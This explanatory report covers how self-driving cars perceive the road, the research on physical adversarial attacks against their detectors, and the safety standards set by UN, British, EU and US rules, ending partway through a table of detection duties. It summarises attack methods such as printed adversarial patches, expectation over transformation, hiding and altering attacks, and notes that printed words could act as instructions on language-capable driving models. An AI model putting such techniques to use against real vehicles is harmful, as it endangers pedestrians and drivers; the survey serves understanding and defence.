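# Safety duties of self-driving cars and the adversarial attacks that threaten them

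## How a self-driving car perceives the road and how perception can be attacked

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. In August 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided about half a million paid trips a week across 15 US cities (Electrek, 2026). A self-driving car has to stay in its lane, keep clear of people and obstacles, and read signs and traffic lights correctly. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) call people's safety a prerequisite for using the technology. They warn that an outsider can interfere with any of these driving tasks by changing what the sensors pick up, for instance with a sticker on a sign or a beam of light. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, meaning a deliberate change to a model's input that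 is chosen to make the model err.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

The term "self-driving" doesn't specify whether a human still has to watch the road. The usual reference for this distinction is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Both levels are driver assistance, so a human must watch the road throughout and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is running, and SAE reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for hardware and software that can do this. According to *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of driving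 software, a Level 3 system can require a person to take over, a Level 4 system needs nobody but works only under limited conditions, and a Level 5 system would work everywhere.

The SAE levels describe the role that designers intended for the human, regardless of what the human does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car as a whole. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only briefly and then leaves the driving to the human.

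The important distinction for attacks is between Level 2 and Level 4, because a Level 4 car may have nobody in it who can correct the system's mistakes. If a doctored sign misleads a Level 2 system, an attentive driver can still step in.

The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions for which the makers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists these conditions as including weather, geography, time of day and the character of the road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives as examples a feature for slow traffic on motorways in fair weather with good lane markings, and a driverless vehicle that stays inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The ODD determines what perception must handle. For example, the driverless vehicle need not detect a pedestrian on an unlit road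 at midnight, because it should drive only in daylight.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of a Level 4 car travelling at 50 km/h, each tenth of a second of delay in reacting brings the car about 1.4 metres closer. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov uses nearly the same example to explain why "milliseconds really matter".

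The camera records the pedestrian as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for colour and brightness. Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that cameras capture colour and texture best, which is why cars rely on them to recognise signs and traffic lights. A single image does not directly measure distance, and poor light degrades it. Two cameras side by side can recover depth from the small difference between their views.

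LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A pulse that bounces off a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after about 0.2 millionths of a second. Sweeping the laser around the car produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the spots where the light hit something, from which software can work out the size, shape and position of objects. Rain, snow and fog scatter the light and spoil the measurement.

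Radar does something similar with radio waves a few millimetres long. Its picture is much sparser, but it can measure distance accurately out to about 200 metres, detect how fast objects are moving, and keep working in rain and snow. Many cars also carry ultrasonic sensors, which time sound echoes over short distances and mostly help with parking.

A perception component is a part of the software that turns these signals into one kind of fact about the road, such as "there is a pedestrian". The component that finds pedestrians is an object detector. It is normally a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that engineers tune on labelled examples. The camera detector outputs a rectangle around the pedestrian, a class ("person") and a confidence score, and the software drops rectangles whose score is too low. Some detectors, such as the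 YOLO family, do everything in a single pass and are fast. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions of the image and then classify them, which is slower but often more accurate. Both names recur throughout the research on attacks. A separate detector works on the LiDAR points and outputs a three-dimensional box.

Next, a tracker links the rectangle in this frame to the rectangles in earlier frames, so that the software has one pedestrian with a path and a speed instead of a string of unrelated detections. The track can also continue through short gaps, such as a frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

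Sensor fusion combines the sources into one estimate. The camera contributes an object's class, LiDAR its position and outline, and radar the speed at which the gap is closing. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes systems that fuse the networks' internal features, their finished detections or their tracks. Whether tracking comes before or after fusion therefore varies from car to car.

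Meanwhile, a localisation component uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map to work out where the car is. Prediction then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions and obey the traffic rules, and the control software applies the brakes to follow the plan.

The planner in this chain works from a list of objects, and it never goes back to the image. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, nothing in the plan calls for braking. Attackers have good reason, then, to aim at perception, and so do the researchers who study them: Shen and colleagues found that more than 86 per cent of the work they reviewed targeted it, mostly the cameras, and that none of it targeted prediction or planning. (Whether one wrong detection actually makes the car do something dangerous is a separate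 matter, since later stages can absorb errors.)

### Modular and end-to-end designs in 2026

The sequence above is the modular design, in which each component passes a readable result to the next. The alternative is the end-to-end design, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a driving decision. Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry overwhelmingly preferred the modular design because engineers could debug it, interpret it and write safety rules into it, and that end-to-end models were used only for demonstrations.

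That description is out of date. In Observer's *How Waabi's Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), the founder of the driving company Waabi says that models that go straight from sensor data to an action have become the more mainstream kind, particularly in what the industry calls Level 2+, where a human is still on board. She calls these models black boxes and is selling an alternative. Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz has signed a production deal to put the AI Driver of Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving models, into its cars within two years.

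Waymo runs the largest driverless service, and its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model with two routes through it. The fast route, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects along with more abstract numerical summaries. The slower route uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to process the scene as a whole. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both routes feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Much of the system is learned, as in an end-to-end design, but Waymo deliberately keeps explicit objects and road layout as intermediate outputs so that other software can check them while the car drives. According to Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*, an independent layer also tests each proposed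 path against physics, traffic rules and the risk of collision, and can intervene.

Nvidia uses a different mixture. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry summit, describes a car in which a classical system and a reasoning model run in parallel and each propose a path, and another layer chooses between them.

Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues against a single end-to-end model in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) because even the best models sometimes produce false output, and a car in traffic cannot reload and try again. His argument is reasonable, but Waymo is defending its own product, and the argument does not show that an end-to-end system with good checks would do worse.

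Companies also disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo (2026) says that more than 200 million miles of driving have shown that cameras are not enough for driverless service at scale. Thirumalai was more careful in Fortune (2025). He would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe, and he pointed out that the companies publish no comparable safety figures. Tesla does have far less driverless experience than Waymo. Electrek puts Tesla's driverless total at 380,000 miles over about a year, a distance Waymo covers in a day.

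Both choices affect what an attacker has to do. A camera-only car has no LiDAR or radar data against which to check a misleading image. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects that a monitor could check for a missing pedestrian. More sensors make an attack harder but not impossible. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that fooled systems combining cameras with LiDAR by keeping the false LiDAR data consistent with the image.

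### What an adversarial example is

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers that performed very well on ordinary pictures would fail on copies with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that people often could not notice. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for them and a quick way to compute them.

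The method borrows from training. To train a network, engineers measure how wrong its output is with a number called the loss, and adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(F(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a camera image written as a list of pixel values, and δ is a list of the same length that holds the change to each pixel. F is the network, θ stands for its parameters, and F(x + δ; θ) is its output for the altered image. The correct answer is y, for instance "stop sign", and L is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from y. The size of the change is ‖δ‖ₚ, where p determines how it is measured. Two common measures are the largest change to any single pixel and the straight-line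 distance between the two images. The attacker must keep the size of the change within a limit, ε. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the stop sign with a photograph of a tree and the network would be right to change its answer.

This version of the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer t, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, the attacker instead minimises the loss measured against t. Chi and colleagues give this targeted form.

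Goodfellow argued that a small ε is enough because networks behave much like weighted sums over short distances. Suppose a score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight whose average size is m. Shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε × m × n. This increase can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is in the hundreds of thousands or millions. Random noise of the same strength does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

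### From pixels to the street

In the formula, the attacker can set each pixel, which would require access to the car's software. A physically realisable attack does not need that access, because the attacker changes an object or the light in the scene that the camera records. A faint change across the whole image would not work here, because the attacker cannot alter everything in view, such as the sky, and the camera would hardly register the change. Many physical attacks therefore limit the area of the change instead of its strength. The change can be as vivid as the attacker likes, but it must fit on a sign, a shirt or a stretch of road. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of this kind, optimised to change a model's output.

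The pattern must then still work after it is printed and filmed by the car's camera. According to Chi and colleagues, printing loses some colours, placement is imprecise, lighting and background vary, and the viewing angle changes as the car moves. Wei and colleagues add that the camera's lens and image processor alter the image before it reaches the network. Distance alone weakens the pattern considerably, because an object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres, with a twenty-fifth of the area, and any fine detail in the pattern has blurred away.

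Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that adversarial images could still work after printing. In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that such images were not a concern for self-driving cars, because a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles, and the altered signs in their tests failed from most of them. Shen and colleagues note that this view did not last long, as two papers in 2018 demonstrated working physical attacks on camera-based object detectors.

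The technique that did most to change the picture is expectation over transformation, which Chi and colleagues credit to Athalye and colleagues. The attacker stops optimising for one image and optimises for the average over many versions of it:

maximise E[L(F(t(x + δ); θ), y)], with t drawn from T, subject to the same limit on δ

Each t is a transformation that imitates a real-world change in how the pattern looks, such as shrinking, tilting, darkening or a shift in colour. T is the set of these transformations and their probabilities, and E is the average over them. In practice, a computer draws a batch of transformations, averages the loss over the batch, improves δ slightly and repeats.

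In an invented example, one pattern raises the loss by 10 in one view and not at all in nine others, while a second raises it by 3 in all ten. The averages are 1 and 3, so optimising for the average selects the second pattern, the one that would keep working as a car drives towards it.

ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack by Chen and colleagues, used this technique to alter stop signs. Gupta and Passerone report that a Faster R-CNN detector consistently misclassified the signs as other objects under physical conditions. However, the average covers only the variations that the attacker thought to include, and simulated shadows differ from real ones. Evtimov and colleagues addressed this by photographing real signs in different surroundings and optimising over the photographs. It is also not always clear which variations matter. Wei and colleagues cite a later study by Sava and colleagues that tested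 13 of them in physical experiments to find out.

### What attackers aim for and what they know

A hiding attack makes the software miss something that is there, which can cause a collision. Gupta and Passerone give the example of a printed pattern, resembling a QR code, that stopped infrared detectors from finding the pedestrian who wore it, across a range of viewing angles. An appearing attack makes the software detect something that is absent, as when a figure of a pedestrian on an electronic display causes a car to brake hard. A sudden stop in fast traffic is dangerous, and a permanent false obstacle can leave a car stranded and block the road.

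An altering attack leaves the thing detected but gets its class or position wrong. Hsiao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Passerone also describe, reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80. (Driving models that process language open up a further possibility, since printed words in the scene may act on them as instructions.)

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, including θ, and can calculate exactly how each change to the input changes the loss. Sato and colleagues used a white-box attack against automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature. They optimised a patch that looks like dirt on the road surface, which caused a lane detection error that steered the car to the left.

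A black-box attacker can only observe how the model behaves, or must build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues looked for positions in the air where an ordinary board, carried by a drone, would make a LiDAR detector miss the vehicle ahead. They needed the detector's confidence scores but not its parameters. Surveys differ on where black-box attacks end. Wei and colleagues class this attack as black-box, while Shen and colleagues call it gray-box, a middle category, because someone beside the road could not normally read those scores.

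Shen and colleagues found that 66.7 per cent of published attacks assumed a white-box attacker, 24.1 per cent a gray-box one and 9.3 per cent a black-box one, with the last two growing more common. Companies keep their driving networks secret, so a real attacker would usually know less than a white-box attacker. Chi and colleagues assume that a real attacker could still practise on an open-source model that does the same job and, with enough money, buy the same sensors or even the same car. Most published success rates therefore assume an attacker who knows more than a stranger at the roadside would, and they often come from tests on a model that anyone can download rather than the one in a commercial robotaxi.

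## What counts as safe enough for a car without a driver

The duty not to endanger life cannot serve as a legal test if it means no danger at all, because any car moving at speed puts someone at some risk. The Department for Transport's consultation on the British safety standard, *Automated vehicles* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect automated cars to have no collisions. Lawmakers and engineers therefore set a limit on the danger, but they disagree about where to set it and how to express it.

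### Four versions of the requirement

Engineers usually want a car to be free from unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would find it morally unacceptable in the circumstances. Over a list of possible harms, the total can be written as

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

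where pᵢ is the probability of harm i over, say, a million miles, and sᵢ is its severity. The definition contains no value at which R becomes unreasonable. Somebody has to judge that, and the judgement often turns on what more the maker could reasonably have done.

A different standard, taken from road traffic law, requires the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. British courts already apply this standard to people, who commit the offence of careless driving if they drive below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. This driver is hypothetical and, unlike real motorists, is always sober, alert and skilled.

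Being safer than the average driver is a lower standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also a purely statistical standard, which applies to the crash rate of a whole fleet and does not directly specify how a car should behave at a particular junction.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, described the fourth version as being as safe as a human driver who causes no "fault accident". The car must never cause a collision through its own fault, but collisions that somebody else caused don't count, even if a good driver would have avoided them.

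### A child runs out from behind a van

A car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. The distance the car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. In a companion paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, one suggestion is that automated cars should beat 1.6 seconds, the response time that courts consider reasonable for a human.

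With hard braking on a dry road (a = 7 m/s²), a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to respond covers 22 metres before the brakes take effect and needs another 14 to stop. The car hits the child at about 45 km/h. An automated system that began braking after half a second would stop in 21 metres, just short of the child. A human who had already slowed to 30 km/h, because a van can hide someone, would stop in about 18 metres even with the same 1.6-second response.

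Suppose an automated car keeps to 50 km/h, takes 1.6 seconds to respond and hits the child. The table compares this collision with a clearer failure, in which the car never detects a child in full view 40 metres ahead. A careful driver in that position would stop about four metres short of the child.

| Standard | Child appears at 25 metres, car responds in 1.6 seconds | Child in full view at 40 metres, car detects nothing |
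|---|---|---|
| Free from unreasonable risk | Fails if the maker could reasonably have made the car respond faster or slow down for the van | Depends on how often the car misses a child and what the maker could have done about it |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Fails if a careful driver would have slowed for the van, otherwise passes | Fails |
| Safer than the average driver | One collision does not settle it | One collision does not settle it |
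| No at-fault collisions | Probably passes, if 50 km/h was lawful | Fails |

In the case of the hidden child, the result depends on whether the comparison includes anticipation. The automated car did as well as a careful human if the comparison starts when the child appears, but worse if it starts a few seconds earlier, when the van came into view. The unreasonable-risk standard can be stricter than either comparison, because a maker could fail it by leaving out an affordable improvement that would have saved the child, even if no human driver could have stopped.

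A fleet that never drives drunk might prevent so many other deaths that it could meet the average-driver standard even if it occasionally failed to detect a child in full view. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths has good reason to accept that trade. The objection is that it can move risk from one group to another, for instance from people inside cars to people on foot.

### The UN rules of June 2026

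In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It held two votes because it works under two treaties with different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition but includes the United States, Canada and China. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and 13 countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement.

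The rules combine two of the four standards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft required an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. On a plain reading, a car that reacts no faster than a human could still fail if its maker could easily have made it faster.

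It is less clear how much the comparison with a human driver will matter, because No. 185 includes it only "as a general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that catalogues vehicle rules, describes a proposal to let each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison, with no method presumed better than another. A manufacturer could compare its car with a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive person with a fixed response time, or check the car against a list of good driving behaviours. The choice could decide the case of the hidden child, because a reference driver who enters the scene at 50 km/h would hit the child too, but the car would fail a check against a list that includes slowing down near parked vans.

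The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR and notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests before they accept it. The rigor of the assessment will therefore depend largely on what each authority demands.

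No. 185 still has to pass an objection period. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections would block it. Otherwise, it enters into force on the day of its adoption, expected at the end of January 2027. The treaty procedure rules out the wait of roughly one month after the vote given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

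The vote was enough to make GTR No. 26 a global technical regulation, but it does not directly bind drivers or manufacturers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for putting some or all of the text into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

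Governments have already begun work on applying and revising both texts. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs show that a workshop on implementation first met on 15 October 2026. That month, Japan proposed that the forum consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may struggle to explain or reproduce such a system's behaviour after an accident.

### Unreasonable risk in American and European law

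The United States has had a version of the unreasonable-risk standard since 1966. Its vehicle safety statute defines safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. If a vehicle has a safety defect in this sense, the manufacturer must recall it. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so no federal authority has to approve a car's driving ability before it goes on sale. For an automated car, the defect rule mostly takes effect after a problem has appeared on the road.

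The US car industry wants to keep unreasonable risk as the test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, suppliers and developers of automated cars, supported the GTR in a letter to NHTSA but objected to many of its provisions, including the comparison with a human driver. Federal standards must be objective and measurable, and the alliance argued that nobody has yet defined a competent and careful driver in measurable terms. It also objected to a draft clause that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", calling this unachievable because sensors can become obscured, other people behave unpredictably and a car needs distance to stop.

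Its objection to an absolute ban on causing collisions is fair, although the word "cause" already excludes many of the collisions it mentions. Its case against the human comparison is weaker, because unreasonable risk is no easier to measure. The Department for Transport records that some respondents to the British government found "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. The phrase also gives manufacturers more room to argue that a particular collision was unavoidable.

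The American position has changed little for now. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance for automated driving, including on safety cases, but the guidance will be voluntary and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

The European Union also uses unreasonable risk as its test, but applies it before a car reaches the road. Its rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to supply documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to the people inside or to other road users.

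### Britain's argument over "careful and competent"

Great Britain has written the comparison with human drivers into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. When judging whether a vehicle passes, the transport secretary must take into account a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport explains that ministers must write this statement with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads will be safer with them than without them.

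The Act allows a standard stricter than equivalence, but in June 2026 the government proposed equivalence as the minimum and published ten draft principles of driving behaviour. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider legal framework to be ready in the second half of 2027.

Before the Act, the Law Commissions consulted on whether automated cars should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, a driver who causes no fault accidents, or an average driver. Every respondent agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In 2022 the Commissions left the decision to ministers. The government then proposed "competent and careful", which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed.

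A 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Several respondents considered careful and competent driving too low a bar. Some felt it implied accepting the current number of deaths on British roads. Others argued that a machine that doesn't get distracted and can detect objects better than a person should also drive better than one. They also expected the public to judge machines more harshly than people, as it already does with trains and aircraft.

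Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and that it would depart from the UN rules. They also warned of longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. If automated cars do save lives, more people would die if a stricter standard delayed their introduction. One respondent added that an overly cautious car might provoke nearby human drivers to drive aggressively.

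The government largely accepted the case against a higher standard. It reasoned that careful and competent driving is already better than average, that people associated mostly the same behaviours with both standards, and that extra British requirements would slow deployment.

However, the complaint about measurement applies to both levels. The Department for Transport concedes that its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and some respondents pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard either. Alignment with the UN rules is a better reason for the government's choice. The argument that a higher standard would delay the cars could be better still, but it depends on how many lives they would save and how long the delay would last, and the consultation estimates neither.

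Public opinion doesn't clearly favour one side. In workshops that the department commissioned, participants moderately supported "careful and competent", and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average. Many also found the phrase ambiguous. A separate report by DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support for the cars.

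### Why the government refused a number

Some participants in the debate wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of them. A number would have avoided arguments about what "careful" means. The government refused mainly because it must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before the vehicle has driven widely in Britain and produced collision figures.

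A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there is one road death for every 200 million miles that people drive, which is close to Britain's rate. If an automated fleet were exactly as dangerous, the probability that it would drive N miles without a death would be about

e^(−N / 200 million)

This probability falls below 5 per cent only when N reaches about 600 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to provide good statistical evidence that it was less likely than human drivers to cause one. Waymo has reported 200 million miles, about a third of that distance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would take fewer miles, but British trials are small and cover limited areas.

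Officials also had trouble choosing which figure for human drivers to use as the comparison. Risk varies between types of road, local data can be sparse, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number, but one will still be needed later. The transport secretary must report every year on whether automated vehicles are meeting the Act's aims, which would be hard to do without figures comparing them with human drivers.

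### What the comparison with a human does

An automated car replaces a human driver, so human driving is the natural measure of whether the change makes roads more dangerous. Roads, signs and traffic laws also assume a driver with human abilities. The comparison works for any technology, and people can understand it. Workshop participants readily described careful driving in terms of behaviour, though not in statistics.

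The standard is still rather loose. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment that compares the car with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, which is much more demanding than a 1.6-second response time. Many respondents in Britain thought it difficult, or even wrong, to compare humans and machines directly. Some noted that automated cars may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A whole fleet can share the same software fault.

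The choice of standard matters a great deal when something fools a car but would fool no human. Comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver separates weaknesses peculiar to machines from tampering that endangers everyone. The altered stop signs in the ShapeShifter experiments still looked like stop signs to people, so a car that drives past one has done worse than that driver would, and the attacker's ingenuity doesn't excuse it. If the attacker had removed the sign altogether, a careful human might have driven on too, and the car would have done no worse.

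Other standards are more lenient about the altered sign. A fleet could remain safer than the average driver as long as such attacks were rare. Under a fault-based standard, the car might keep a clean record if the attacker's share of the blame is counted. Under the unreasonable-risk standard, the answer depends on the probability pᵢ of an attack, which past frequency does not reliably predict because attackers choose when and where to act. A trick that nobody has used in ten years can become common soon after somebody publishes it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE proposal to judge whether the risk from a performance problem is unreasonable by how often it occurs and how severe it is within the car's declared operating conditions. That works reasonably well for worn sensors or heavy rain, but there is no frequency data for an attack that has not been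 used before.

The human comparison is stricter, but it is difficult to test. A driving examiner who watches a learner obey ten ordinary stop signs can safely assume that the learner would also obey one with a few stickers on it. The British government similarly reasons that vehicles which behave carefully and competently will, as a fleet, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference can fail for a neural network, which may read every ordinary sign correctly and still misread an altered one that no person would mistake.

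## From the safety standard to duties about obstacles, pedestrians, signs, lights and lane lines

The "careful and competent" standard describes a driver, but an engineer who builds a perception component needs a list of what the software must detect and at what distance. Regulators have partly specified this by listing the behaviour they expect of the car. The rest follows mostly from how fast cars travel and how well they brake.

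### From ten principles to five objects

The Department for Transport derived its draft principles from descriptions of good driving. It sorted the behaviours that people had named into five themes, such as hazard perception and obeying traffic rules, and wrote at least one principle for each. It then added others, for instance on the design limits of automated vehicles. Under the draft of June 2026, self-driving vehicles should:

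1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including signs, road markings and temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards in good time
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
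7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

Principle 1 creates the duties about signs, traffic lights and lane lines, since a car cannot obey a sign that its software has not detected. Principle 3 covers obstacles, and Principles 3 and 7 together cover pedestrians. These duties hold in rain as well as in sunshine under Principle 4, and Principle 9 requires a safe strategy for conditions in which the car can no longer meet them.

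The wording of the principles may still change. The department asked for comments on each one and said it would publish a summary afterwards. It left out cyber resilience, which it wants to handle elsewhere in the regulatory framework, so no principle mentions deliberate interference with what the car perceives.

European law is more explicit about objects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an ADS to detect and respond to objects including pedestrians, cyclists, lost cargo, traffic signs and road markings. The list is open-ended. Like the British draft, it doesn't name traffic lights, but a general duty to follow the country's traffic rules covers them. The ADS must also anticipate risks from pedestrians hidden from view, and brake or steer in an emergency when obstacles appear suddenly. The regulation's definition of operational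 safety covers missed and false detections even when nothing in the system has broken. For example, a detector may overlook a pedestrian while working as designed.

The UN requirements are broader. In comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) summarised the draft as requiring the car to comply with traffic rules, detect and respond to relevant objects, prevent collisions and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Sidley describes the performance requirements as general and qualitative. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their cars comply with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

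China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that China was basing its national rules on the draft but adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The UN's own guidance on applying its rules could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

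Which objects count as relevant is not fully settled. An annex to the UN draft describes the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A car should brake for a cow, and probably for a dog if the driver behind has room to stop, but not for an insect, so the duty covers only objects that matter to the drive.

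The public seems to want these abilities tested directly. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 59 per cent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20 per cent supported it somewhat. The test would check whether a car detects and responds to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver does.

### How far ahead the car must perceive

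A car has to detect an obstacle while it still has room to stop. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², the stopping-distance formula d = vt + v²/2a gives:

- at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres
- at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), 13.9 + 64.3 = 78 metres

Doubling a car's speed more than triples its stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The faster car therefore has to make the same decision about an object from further away, where the object takes up less than a tenth as much of the image.

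Firm braking is acceptable in an emergency but not at every stop sign. The European Commission limits the combined acceleration of automated vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to 2.4 m/s², unless traffic rules specify otherwise or an emergency justifies more. Braking at that rate, a shuttle bus travelling at 50 km/h needs about 47 metres to stop, so its software must recognise a stop sign from twice as far away as an emergency stop would require.

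The car has to detect pedestrians beyond its own lane. A stop from 50 km/h takes about 2.8 seconds in total, during which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.9 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. A pedestrian who is on the pavement when the car is 23 metres away can be in front of it before it stops, so the software has to account for the person's direction and speed as well as their position.

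Traffic lights can change at any moment, so one correct reading is not enough. In Britain the amber light lasts three seconds. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs 39 metres to stop. If the light turns amber when the car is too close to stop, the car reaches the line within 2.8 seconds, just before the light turns red. The software must therefore report the light's state correctly from about 39 metres out until the car reaches the line.

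A car that misreads lane lines can have little time to correct its course. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If a mistaken lane estimate turns the car by one degree at 100 km/h, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and crosses the line in under two seconds. European law classes steering within a lane as an operational function, which works over milliseconds, and choosing a lane as a tactical one, which works over seconds.

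The table lists the five duties for a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. The obstacle and pedestrian distances assume firm braking, and the stop sign and traffic light distances assume gentle braking.

| Object | What to detect | What must be right | By when | What the car must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Anything on or entering the car's path that it cannot safely drive over | Position, size and speed | At least 23 metres away | Brake or steer around it |
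| Pedestrian | A person on the road or close enough to step into it | Position, direction and speed | At least 23 metres away, including people still on the pavement | Slow down early, then give way or stop |
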